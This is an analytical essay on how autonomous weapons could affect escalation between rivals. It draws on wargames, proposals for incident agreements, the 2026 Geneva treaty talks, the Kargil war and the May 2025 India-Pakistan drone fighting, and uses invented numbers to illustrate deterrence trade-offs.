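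A supervisor with 20 seconds could not do what Petrov did in 1983. But a swarm's mistake would matter far less than a mistaken nuclear launch, and people would still decide what to do after the machines had fought. Petrov's case is most relevant to that later decision, when someone would have to ask whether the enemy really had fired first and would probably have minutes or hours to find out.

Human operators might not be as sceptical as Petrov. Horowitz warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot air-defence system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly friendly fire. Horowitz also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed problems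 it had not pointed out and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The history of false alarms may also make human judgement look better than it is, because a false alarm that ended in full nuclear war would have left nobody to study it.

### Machines that cannot stop, and machines to blame

A government that wants to end a fight has to convince its enemy that the attacks will stop. Leys describes a hypothetical war in the South China Sea in which the United States sends out a few stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. The two countries then destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire, but a submersible that hasn't received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they can't call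 off the others until they replace their satellites, and China abandons the talks.

Schelling argued that coercion needs a believable promise as well as a believable threat. "Stop, or we will keep sinking your ships" only works if the ships will be safe once the enemy stops. Leys compares autonomous submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting for years after 1945 because they did not know, or did not believe, that the war was over. Those soldiers were too few and isolated to threaten the peace, but a modern submersible could sink a warship.

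The scenario is only partly futuristic, since the American CAPTOR, which Leys also mentions, is a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it recognises the sound of an enemy ship. A timer would remove some of the danger. If the submersibles had shut down after ten days without new orders, the cruiser would have survived. But an enemy who guessed the time limit could wait in port until it expired, so a navy at war might well choose a long limit or none.

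Autonomy may also help end a crisis. In Leys's scenario, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several prominent Turkish politicians. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, and the American public agrees. The United States doesn't want to fight Russia, and Moscow's claim that the targeting software may have failed gives Washington a way to refuse. It can argue that a possible accident does not oblige it to use force, and can ask for international inspections or the withdrawal of the batteries.

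In this case the excuse of a malfunction is useful even though people have died, and the victim's ally needs it most. But because no outsider can disprove it, a government could also order an attack and blame the software. This doubt also makes threats less effective, because an attack that a rival can dismiss as a possible malfunction shows less resolve than one carried out by a pilot.

### RAND's wargame

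Most of these arguments rest on hypothetical scenarios. RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* examined some of them through a wargame. The game set China against the United States and its allies, chiefly Japan, in a future East Asia where all of them had large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda described the players' moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation that publishes security research.

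The crisis began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported Chinese decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China just watched, and then its AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the Americans and failed.

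China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their autonomous aircraft. Nobody had died so far. The two allies decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

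Fukuda suggests that the Chinese side may have seen its attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk because they killed no one. If so, the game is a clear example of an error that might be more likely when both sides have autonomous weapons. China expected its rivals to tolerate the loss of machines, and they did for a while, but then they retaliated against a target with people inside.

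RAND explained the escalation partly by how each side combined humans and machines. On the American and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. RAND considered this the safer combination, since people can stop to think and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. But it also left the allies reacting to China's moves. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines, so its choices were harder to understand and its losses harder to accept.

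The side with the supposedly safer combination caused the first deaths. Keeping its own people out of danger did not protect the Chinese submariners. In the rule B > C + qL, C can therefore be low for one side while q is high if the other side still sends crews, because the first side's attack may kill people and force its rival to respond. When both sides have autonomous weapons but only one has replaced most of its crews, the leaders with few people at risk could be particularly likely to misjudge the danger.

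RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account supports that less clearly than it supports the idea that machines can cause misunderstandings. The decision to sink the submarine came after a series of provocations, when human players had lost patience, and the blockade caused confusion because of the AI's reasoning rather than its speed.

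The findings on signals are also mixed. Crewed forces seemed better for deterrence, yet players did not necessarily see replacing them with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve, as the allies did with their missile defences. This is an odd signal to rely on, because a rival can't see from outside whether a ship's defences will wait for a human's approval before firing. China didn't react in the game, perhaps because it wasn't impressed or hadn't understood the signal.

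RAND described its work as exploratory, and a single game can't show that autonomy caused the outcome without a comparison game between crewed forces. Later games only partly support RAND's findings. In a 2023 CSIS experiment, not knowing about a rival's AI was associated with more forceful responses only in the last round, which fits the RAND game, where misunderstandings became dangerous gradually. But players in the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game refused to give their ships' defences full autonomy, while RAND's players had used full autonomy as a signal. People may have grown more cautious since 2020, or the different scenarios may explain the players' different choices.

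*Human vs. Machine* (2024) used another game, which placed an American carrier group among many small Chinese militia boats, to study how AI-enabled weapons affect escalation. It compared the choices of human players with those of language models and found that they overlapped heavily. The overlap is useful to researchers who want to run such games cheaply with models as players, but it doesn't show whether the weapons made the crisis worse.

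### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement to reduce the chance that an accident turns into a war. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met on or over the high seas. The new agreement would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy and a procedure for notifying each other. The United States and China could build it on the talks they already hold about incidents at sea.

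The ramming in Leys's South China Sea story shows how this might help. Before the patrol, the United States would tell China that some of the escorts were autonomous and would keep a certain distance from other aircraft. The escorts would broadcast their identity, and a standard warning if anything came too close. After the collision with the Chinese drone, American officials would use an agreed channel to explain that the escort had acted to protect a pilot. China might not believe them, but it would have been told about the escorts beforehand.

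According to CNAS, the 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them, and Soviet warships were still deliberately pushing against American ships in the 1980s. Horowitz says that it lowered the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Such agreements can prevent accidents between governments that want to avoid them, but they do little to stop a government that intends to harass its rival. CNAS doubts that one would have saved the American Reaper that a Russian fighter hit in 2023. Agreements may still limit the damage when forces do clash. Soldiers died when Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border in 2020, but earlier agreements to keep weapons away from the border had led them to use fists and clubs instead of guns.

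Verification is harder for autonomous weapons than it was for warships, because autonomy depends mostly on software. CNAS sorted possible rules by whether a rival could check compliance.

| A rival could probably check | A rival probably could not check |
|---|---|
| Where a craft is and how it moves | Whether a person or a program controls it |
| Its lights, markings and broadcasts | When its software or operator would open fire |
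| Whether it follows the rules in routine encounters | How many craft are in the area |
| In some cases, which weapons it carries | How its owner would react to losing it |

The last entry on the right matters most for the belief that using force is low-risk when both sides have autonomous weapons. No agreement could settle that question, because the answer depends on intentions that may change during a crisis.

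The left-hand column is more promising. Both sides could see a minimum distance between their swarms, and it would give people more time. At the speeds in the earlier example, moving the swarms from 2 to 30 kilometres apart would extend the time before they met from 20 seconds to five minutes. Altmann and Sauer consider a broader version, in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between their swarms, but they doubt that any state would accept the loss of military capability. A separation rule that applied only in peacetime would sacrifice less capability, but it would do less once a crisis had begun.

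Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" in each weapon that would record what its sensors detected and which commands it received, so that investigators could check some claims after an incident. A state under suspicion would hand the encrypted record to an international body. They designed this to enforce a ban, but it could also show whether a claim of malfunction was true. That would help a government prove that it had not meant to attack, and make it harder to pass off a deliberate attack as a software fault. However, the boxes might not survive a clash, and a verified answer would sometimes remove the doubt that lets leaders back down.

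CNAS recommends that the United States first announce its own rules for uncrewed craft, then ask China for small changes to existing agreements, and later negotiate a more ambitious agreement. That agreement would include radio frequencies for uncrewed craft to communicate with crewed ones, and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Tom Shugart, who wrote the CNAS report, told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by going first because it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway. Accidents could still happen if only the United States followed the rules, but there would be fewer than if neither country did.

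Under the CNAS proposal, either side could at any time suspend every rule except those on nuclear weapons. That might make the agreement easier to sign, but a side could suspend those rules just as a serious crisis began. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. CNAS also found that China seemed to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, so it might stop answering when relations were at their worst. An incidents agreement could probably prevent some crises, but leaders should not count on it to control one that has already started.

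### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Many governments want binding limits on autonomous weapons. They have discussed these limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that already bans weapons such as blinding lasers. By November 2026, when the parties met to decide whether to begin negotiating a new law, more than 100 states were pushing for one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

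The attempt failed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, explains that the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that most others support. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

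Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc and the Guardian name Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American opposition. These accounts may be compatible. Bot Mutiny had reported before the conference that both countries were trying to block binding rules, and Russia may have been the last to hold out.

Altmann and Sauer favour a ban because it would deal with the swarm problem directly if states obeyed it. They admit that inspections would prove little, because a state could change the software back within minutes. CNAS considers large-scale deployment at sea and in the air inevitable and would rather focus on rules for encounters. After the failure in Geneva, such rules look more realistic for the next few years, because two rivals could adopt them without waiting for the other 126 parties.

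## Limited fighting between nuclear-armed states

Rules for encounters can help governments that want to avoid a fight, but nuclear-armed rivals have sometimes started one on purpose and tried to keep it small. Whether autonomous weapons would make that more common depends partly on how nuclear weapons affect small wars, which strategists have argued about since the 1950s.

### The paradox and its opposite

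The stability–instability paradox is the claim that stable nuclear deterrence makes limited conventional fighting more likely. If two rivals each have a second-strike capability, neither could gain from starting a nuclear war. Each may then feel confident that the other won't start one over a border post, and feel free to fight over it with conventional weapons. The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954. Strategists usually credit the paradox to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Robert Jervis argued more generally in 1984 that stability at the level of all-out nuclear war reduces stability at lower levels of violence.

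Snyder was less committed to the idea than its later fame suggests. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reread the essay for *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). He found that Snyder had presented the paradox as a point other strategists often made, then added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

The opposite argument is that nuclear weapons discourage small wars as well as large ones, because small wars can grow. If a fight over a border post might spread to cities and end in nuclear war, a government that fears that outcome has reason to leave the post alone.

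These arguments cannot both be fully right, because the first holds only if a small war is very unlikely to turn nuclear, and the second only if that chance is high enough to frighten leaders. Each could still be right about a different level of violence. Leaders might think an artillery duel safe and an armoured invasion far too dangerous, and so fight many duels but never invade. However, nobody knows where between the two the serious danger begins, and two rivals may well disagree about it.

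### The Kargil war

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which separates the Indian and Pakistani parts of Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions around Kargil. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten India's supply routes. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were independent fighters, but most belonged to its Northern Light Infantry. More than a thousand people died in the fighting, which lasted until July.

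According to Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), Pakistan's leaders expected to have a local military advantage, and they were largely right. Indian troops had to attack uphill, mostly above 15,000 feet, under artillery and machine-gun fire. They also expected other countries to take Pakistan's side over Kashmir, which was wishful thinking. Most importantly, Pakistan's leaders believed the risk of nuclear war would keep India from responding with full-scale war. Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, told Kapur that it was "always possible" for a conventional conflict "to get out of hand", and that this had deterred India.

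India limited its response by ruling out full-scale war and not attacking across the Line of Control. It did increase its infantry around Kargil from fewer than ten battalions in May to more than fifty by late July, and it moved warships into position to threaten a blockade of Karachi. In 1965, India had answered a Pakistani attack on Kashmir by widening the war to other parts of the border. Doing so again would have let its army fight on better ground, but it sent its soldiers up the mountains instead.

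Pakistan, which had lost hundreds of soldiers, withdrew under a deal that the United States brokered. In return, President Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in efforts to settle the Kashmir dispute.

### Why Kapur rejects the paradox

Many scholars consider Kargil a good example of the paradox, but Kapur argues that they have the logic backwards. The paradox came from Cold War Europe, where the potential attacker, the Soviet Union, was also the stronger side. If nuclear war was very unlikely, it could hope to overrun Western Europe with its larger army. In South Asia, Pakistan wanted to change the border but was weaker than India. It could roughly match India near the border for the first few weeks of a war, but estimates Kapur cites give India 28 divisions to Pakistan's 21 after about six weeks. If Pakistan's leaders had thought nuclear war very unlikely, they would have had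 to expect India to use that advantage.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose the stronger state would gain 20 by winning an all-out conventional war, lose 10 in fighting it, and lose another 1,000 if it turned nuclear. If n is the chance of that happening, the state will fight only if

20 > 10 + 1,000n

This means n has to be below 1 per cent. In Europe, the stronger state, the Soviet Union, was the one that might start the war, so raising n above 1 per cent would prevent it. The United States tried to do this by putting troops and nuclear weapons in the path of a Soviet invasion. In South Asia, the stronger state, India, would be responding to an attack. Raising n above 1 per cent stops India from using its whole army, which makes a small attack safer for Pakistan.

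Pakistan also has to consider that a small war might grow even if neither side wants it to. Suppose it would gain 5 by seizing some territory and lose 2 in the fighting, and there is a 1-in-20 chance that the fighting grows into all-out war. It will attack only if

5 > 2 + 0.05 × 1,000n

Pakistan therefore attacks only if n is between 1 and 6 per cent. Fear of the Indian army deters it when n is lower, and fear of nuclear war when n is higher. Kapur also accepts that Pakistan would not risk a limited attack if even that were likely to turn nuclear.

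Kapur's explanation fits Kargil better than the simple paradox does, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The interviews took place in 2004, years after the events, so those involved could have attributed to their actions a strategy they did not have at the time. Benazir Bhutto, the most explicit witness, was out of office during Kargil and was explaining why Pakistan had supported an insurgency in Kashmir since 1989. The disagreement is also partly about the meaning of strategic stability. Kapur defines it as a low chance that a conventional war will turn nuclear. If it means only that neither side would start a nuclear war over a small attack, it can still be said that Pakistan relied on it, and Kapur agrees that Pakistan's planners assumed this.

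### Where autonomous weapons would enter

If Pakistan could seize or harass the same territory with autonomous weapons, its losses in the fighting might fall from 2 to 0.5. In the example, it would then attack at any n between 1 and 9 per cent. But if the weapons also doubled the chance that the fighting would grow, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, the upper limit should be 4.5 per cent. If Pakistan's leaders noticed that their losses had fallen but missed the added danger, they would wrongly decide to attack whenever n was between 4.5 and 9 per cent.

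Autonomous weapons would also give India more choices, as cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already do. The danger of nuclear war protects Pakistan best when India has to choose between invading and doing nothing. If India can strike back without invading, Pakistan can no longer expect a small attack to go unpunished. That might deter Pakistan, or the two countries might start exchanging limited strikes.

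Indian leaders had begun looking for such options soon after Kargil. V. P. Malik, who led the army during the war, told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way" and that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, so could India. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India massed about 500,000 troops on the border but withdrew them the next year without attacking. It sent forces across the Line of Control in 2016 after an attack on an army base, and launched an air strike in Pakistan in 2019 after an attack killed 40 paramilitary police.

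India has grown more confident since 2005, and the clashes have become more serious. Kapur thought that year that India's growing confidence could make the region calmer, because India mainly wanted to keep the existing border.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus between them. Pakistan denied involvement, called the attack a false-flag operation and offered to join an investigation, but India refused. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) reports that some former Indian officials distrusted such offers because, in their view, Pakistan did nothing with the evidence India gave it after the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

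The fighting lasted from 7 to 10 May 2025. *Four Days in May*, a Stimson Center working paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs it and was published later that month. Clary could not confirm some of both governments' claims, and false reports had spread widely, so parts of this account may change.

| When | What India used | What Pakistan used |
|---|---|---|
| Early on 7 May | Cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery shells, munitions carried by drones | Air defences and probably fighters, against Indian jets |
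| Night of 7–8 May and next morning | Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, with target drones probably as decoys | Drones, many of them cheap and basic (by India's account) |
| Night of 8–9 May | Armed drones | More drones, including the Turkish-made Songar (by India's account) |
| Night of 9–10 May | Cruise missiles and rockets, with Harops and decoy drones | Larger Yiha-III attack drones and short-range ballistic missiles |

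India began shortly after midnight on 7 May by striking nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. Two were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not struck since 1971. India avoided military targets and says it used a military hotline to tell Pakistan so. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts that many terrorists were there, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly been clearing people out of likely targets.

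Within hours, Pakistan shot down several Indian jets. It first claimed five, then six, and seven by the time Dawn published *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India conflict* (2026). Clary found supporting evidence for up to four. India said that all its pilots were safe. Its jets had not attacked Pakistan's air defences because India wanted to avoid killing soldiers, and this restraint may have contributed to the losses. Clary thinks the crisis could have ended that day. India had punished Pakistan for the Pahalgam attack, and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India.

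That night, according to India, Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles. Pakistan denied making any such attacks until the last night of the fighting. Videos and eyewitness accounts show Indian air defences firing heavily, so Clary accepts that Pakistan probably attacked but is unsure on what scale. The next morning, India sent Harpys and Harops against Pakistani air-defence radars and described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistanis who believed their government's denial thought India had attacked without provocation. Even those who didn't believe it may have found the response excessive, because it reached Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities. According to Dawn's *India's ‘Israeli drone’ gamble*, Pakistan reported four injured soldiers and one dead civilian, and said it had stopped 29 of the drones with jamming and gunfire.

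Both sides sent more drones the following night. Pakistan's attacks now covered 36 locations, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. India said one of its drones had destroyed a radar, and Pakistan said it had shot down 48 Indian drones by midday on 9 May.

On 8 May, US Vice President J. D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". A day later, after what officials described as alarming intelligence, he phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a high chance of "dramatic escalation". Officials did not say what the intelligence was, but Clary suggests that it may have concerned preparations to launch missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The call came before the heaviest strikes, so those strikes cannot have caused it.

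### The air bases and the ceasefire

The fighting escalated sharply on the night of 9–10 May, but the order of events is in dispute. Some Indian reports say that shortly after midnight India intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile about 130 kilometres from the border. At about 2.30 a.m., Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people there. India struck at least eleven military sites that night. An Indian air marshal said that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, it was time to strike "where it would hurt". Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, described Pakistan's missiles as a response to India's, saying that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to Reuters interviews that BusinessWorld reprinted.

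Satellite images confirm that India damaged most of the air bases it named, though not badly enough to disable them. Pakistan claimed major damage to Indian bases, but Clary found no clear images to support this. India admitted limited damage at four places.

Nur Khan is just over a mile from the headquarters of the organisation that plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. At 7.30 that morning, Reuters quoted Pakistan's military as saying the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees those weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. Clary considers the announcement the most overt nuclear signal of the four days, though he found less open nuclear signalling overall than in many earlier crises between the two countries.

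By then, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had apparently persuaded Pakistan's army chief to seek a ceasefire. The two countries' directors of military operations agreed on one by hotline that afternoon. President Trump announced it before either government did and credited American mediation. India says the two militaries arranged it themselves.

The course of the crisis fits parts of both theories. India used far more force than at Kargil, apparently because it was confident that Pakistan would not respond with nuclear weapons. This is the stability–instability paradox, with the stronger country as the attacker. But India avoided moving its army in ways that threatened invasion, which suggests that it still feared where a larger war might lead. Kapur had also argued that nuclear danger helps Pakistan by drawing in outsiders, and it drew in the United States within two days.

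### How autonomous the drones were

The Harpy comes closest to being an autonomous weapon in this conflict, because it can find a radar by its signals and attack it without an operator. The Harop is a newer variant. It is unclear whether Indian operators picked the radars in advance or let the munitions select them. There is no good public evidence that Pakistan's drones selected their own targets.

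The fighting therefore shows what can happen when two nuclear-armed rivals both have uncrewed weapons, but it wasn't a clear case of mutual possession as defined here. India may have used autonomous weapons, but only against one kind of target.

Drones added to the fighting between soldiers in this conflict but did not replace it. Civilians had died before the first drone flew. Clary estimates that fewer than 200 people died on both sides combined, more than 50 of them from firing near the Line of Control, where soldiers used small arms, mortars and artillery as they had for decades.

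Crew safety probably doesn't explain much about when each side used drones. Neither side seems to have flown a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. India could already strike from its own side of the border with cruise missiles, so switching to drones on 8 May did little to protect pilots from the risks of flying over Pakistan. India seems to have valued drones at least as much for doing less damage and making its response look limited.

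### Whether drones replaced heavier strikes

Several analysts saw the drones as a sign of restraint. The Indian analyst Basrur, writing during the fighting, called them generally the least escalatory military step and said both sides were using them to test each other's defences. The Diplomat (2025) said drones allow "controlled escalation" because they make action easier, politically and operationally, while reducing the danger that follows. This is close to Leys's forecast of more frequent but less dangerous crises.

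The best evidence that drones replaced heavier weapons comes from 8 and 9 May. India had already fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and could have fired more, but it answered drones with drones. Pakistan seems to have held back its ballistic missiles until the last night. For about two days, each government may have used drones where it would otherwise have used missiles. But India fired missiles both before and after the drone exchanges, so drones did not replace heavier weapons over the crisis as a whole.

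Drones may have delayed the strikes on the air bases by giving both sides a way to respond while they decided what to do next. That would be valuable, because American officials needed time to get involved. But drones caused a delay only if missile attacks would have come sooner without them. If Clary is right that the crisis might have ended on 7 May, Pakistan might have decided, without drones, that shooting down several jets was enough. The drone attacks would then have prolonged a crisis that was about to end.

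There is a stronger case that drones helped the missiles get through. India aimed its drones at air-defence radars, and each radar it destroyed made Pakistan less able to threaten Indian aircraft later. Drones that missed may also have helped, because crews may switch off their radars if they fear a weapon that homes in on the signal. On 10 May, India sent Harops and decoys along with its cruise missiles and got through defences that had brought down several of its jets three days earlier. Pakistan's drones had a similar purpose if Indian officials are right that they were testing air defences and gathering intelligence. Pakistan seems to have gained less from them, since India apparently intercepted most of the weapons Pakistan launched afterwards.

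India could have chosen radars on 8 May to prepare for a larger attack, or it could have chosen them because hitting them would kill few people and send a mild message, and then discovered two days later that it had made a larger attack easier. The Pakistani officers who were losing radars couldn't know which motive India had. Basrur judges drones to be a restrained move, with the exception that they may be a prelude to something else, and a defender usually finds out too late when they are.

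Drones also gave India a reason to escalate. The air marshal said the attack on the air bases was a response to Pakistan's repeated drone raids, although those raids had done little damage. Like Israel after the Iranian drone flight of 2018, India apparently decided that shooting drones down was not enough, and attacked something its rival valued more. India may have used the raids to justify an attack it already wanted to make, since it had lost jets and probably wanted to avenge them. But its response suggests that uncrewed attacks can provoke serious retaliation even when they fail.

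The two countries' rules for responding could make this worse. India said it was matching Pakistan's intensity. Pakistan's policy, according to an earlier article in The Diplomat (2025), is "quid-pro-quo plus", or returning slightly more than it receives. If one side always matches the last attack and the other responds with 20% more force, attacks will be about two and a half times as large after five rounds. The two sides also have to agree on which attack came last, and Pakistan's denials made public agreement impossible.

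### What the two sides learned

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan, and compared the crisis with four types of crisis that Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald described in 2019. The types differ in whether either side has strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control escalation |
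|---|---|---|
| Weak reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Stability–instability | Brinkmanship |
| Strong reasons to use nuclear weapons first | Staircase | Firestorm |

In a brinkmanship crisis, nobody would choose nuclear war, but events might lead to it anyway. In a staircase crisis, leaders escalate deliberately, step by step, and might choose to use nuclear weapons as one of those steps. A firestorm crisis combines both dangers.

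McClafferty places the May 2025 crisis in the stability–instability box, with more violence than earlier crises, and finds that nearly all the escalation was deliberate. Clary largely agrees that both governments adjusted their attacks with care, though each sometimes surprised the other. Autonomous weapons could move a similar crisis right in the table, into brinkmanship, if they left leaders less time to decide or made an accident look deliberate. They might also move it down if they threatened nuclear forces.

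But the classification depends on what people believed. McClafferty argues that both sides took greater risks because they thought they had the crisis under control. If they were wrong, May 2025 was closer to brinkmanship than it seemed to those involved. With drones and aircraft from both sides crowded near the border, a crash or a stray missile could have shown how little control they had. Even in peacetime, in 2022, India had accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan.

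Most Pakistani experts reject the stability–instability label. Pakistan's nuclear policy is meant to convince India that even a conventional attack could lead to nuclear use, so no limited war would be safe. Modi declared after the ceasefire that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and described strikes like those of 7 May as a new normal. Pakistan replied that its own attacks had ended any illusion of Indian superiority. According to McClafferty, India's confidence rests on its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That seems a weak basis, because the pledge binds only India, and Pakistan is more likely to be losing a conventional war.

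Each government could therefore enter the next crisis believing that boldness worked in the last one. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to start where India and Pakistan stopped on 10 May. Joshua White, in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*, warned that drones and loitering munitions had complicated how both militaries interpret the escalation ladder, their ranking of attacks from mild to severe. India may have ranked its drone attacks as mild because they did little damage, while Pakistan's military called them a "serious provocation" because they reached major cities.

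Drone attacks may also become common outside crises. Ali (2025), writing for a Pakistani think tank, quotes an adviser at the United States Institute of Peace who thought that rounds of missile and drone attacks could become as routine as artillery fire on the Line of Control. That might make each round less alarming, but drones can reach radars and air bases across the country, while artillery along the line mostly threatens nearby soldiers and villages.

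Krepon suggested, based on the Cold War, that the worst crises tend to come in the first fifteen years of a nuclear rivalry. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, 27 years after their 1998 nuclear tests. The 1999 Kargil war was much deadlier than the 2025 fighting, which supports his suggestion, but the 2025 strikes reached much further into both countries.

Clary told Reuters that India and Pakistan should not conclude that they can fight without the conflict going nuclear. Their record gives little basis for that conclusion. Since 1998, they have had about five crises in which one or both massed troops or used force across the Line of Control, and none turned nuclear. Even if the crises were all alike, five without nuclear use would rule out only a risk above about 45 per cent per crisis, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The true risk is surely far lower, but five crises alone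 are too few to show whether it is one in a thousand or one in twenty.

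## How conventional autonomous strikes could threaten nuclear forces

In May 2025, Indian drones attacked Pakistan's air-defence radars, and two nights later Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear planning headquarters. A Pakistani officer could reasonably have wondered whether both attacks were part of a plan to leave the country unable to retaliate.

A strike meant to be limited can still endanger the other side's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons could make that more likely by making such strikes cheaper, or by hitting something their owner would have left alone. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke judged that swarms alone were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because of their cost and limits on production. They thought using AI around nuclear forces, or against them, was a greater danger.

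### From a radar to a missile base

Suppose a government wants to fly patrols along a rival's coast and sends autonomous aircraft to destroy the air defences there. Those defences also protect an airfield that holds some of the rival's nuclear-armed bombers. Their radars feed the network that would warn of a nuclear attack, and their communication links also carry orders to missile units inland. The strike would therefore weaken the rival's ability to protect its bombers, detect a nuclear attack and send orders to its missile units, though the attacker may think it has only destroyed a few air-defence batteries.

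Real forces are entangled in similar ways. SIPRI points out that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and that Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. An army that destroys an Iskander launcher to protect its own troops may also destroy part of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

Counterforce attacks target a rival's military forces, including the nuclear weapons it would retaliate with. In a 2025 analysis, SIPRI expects autonomy to improve conventional weapons that already have some counterforce potential. Autonomy could help these weapons reach further, search for longer and keep working when jamming cuts their radio links. SIPRI warns that such weapons may embolden a state to attack nuclear forces, while a state facing them may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons first. SIPRI bases this warning on incentives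 and cites no case in which either has happened.

Autonomy also adds a risk of hitting the wrong target. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, worry that an autonomous weapon could strike part of a regional command network that is connected to the nuclear one. A loitering munition like the Harpy could do this because it homes in on a radar's signal, which doesn't show whether the radar also serves nuclear forces. Planners could program the munition to avoid certain areas, but they would need to know where the sensitive radars are, and rivals have good reason to hide that.

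### The pressure to use weapons before losing them

After such a strike, the rival's leaders have to judge whether they could still retaliate if a nuclear attack followed. If they doubt it, they may feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them, as Johnson expects weaker nuclear states to feel when facing swarms.

Some invented numbers show how much doubt it would take. Let a be the chance, in the leaders' own estimate, that the strike is the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. If it is and they wait, they lose 1,000. If they launch first, they lose 900 whatever the strike was, because the rival retaliates with what it has left. If they wait and the strike was limited after all, they lose nothing more. Launching first is the smaller loss only if

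1,000a > 900

so a has to be above 90 per cent. Few conventional strikes would make leaders that sure. In the CSIS wargame of 2023, the attacker hit early-warning radars and bomber bases, and players generally still responded with conventional force, though they also knew that their side could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

A much lower chance of attack is enough to justify smaller steps. Suppose that sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons brings a loss of 5 but would cut the loss from a real attack from 1,000 to 800. Leaders should send them out if 200a is more than 5, which means if the chance of an attack, a, is above 2.5 per cent. Use-or-lose pressure would therefore probably lead first to dispersed missiles and higher alerts. Horowitz and colleagues also expect frightened governments to give field commanders more authority to launch, or to automate more of the launch process.

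These steps can make a crisis worse even if nobody wants a nuclear war. The attacker sees missile launchers leaving their bases and has to judge whether they are hiding or getting ready to fire. If the attacker raises its own alert in response, the first government's estimate of a goes up again.

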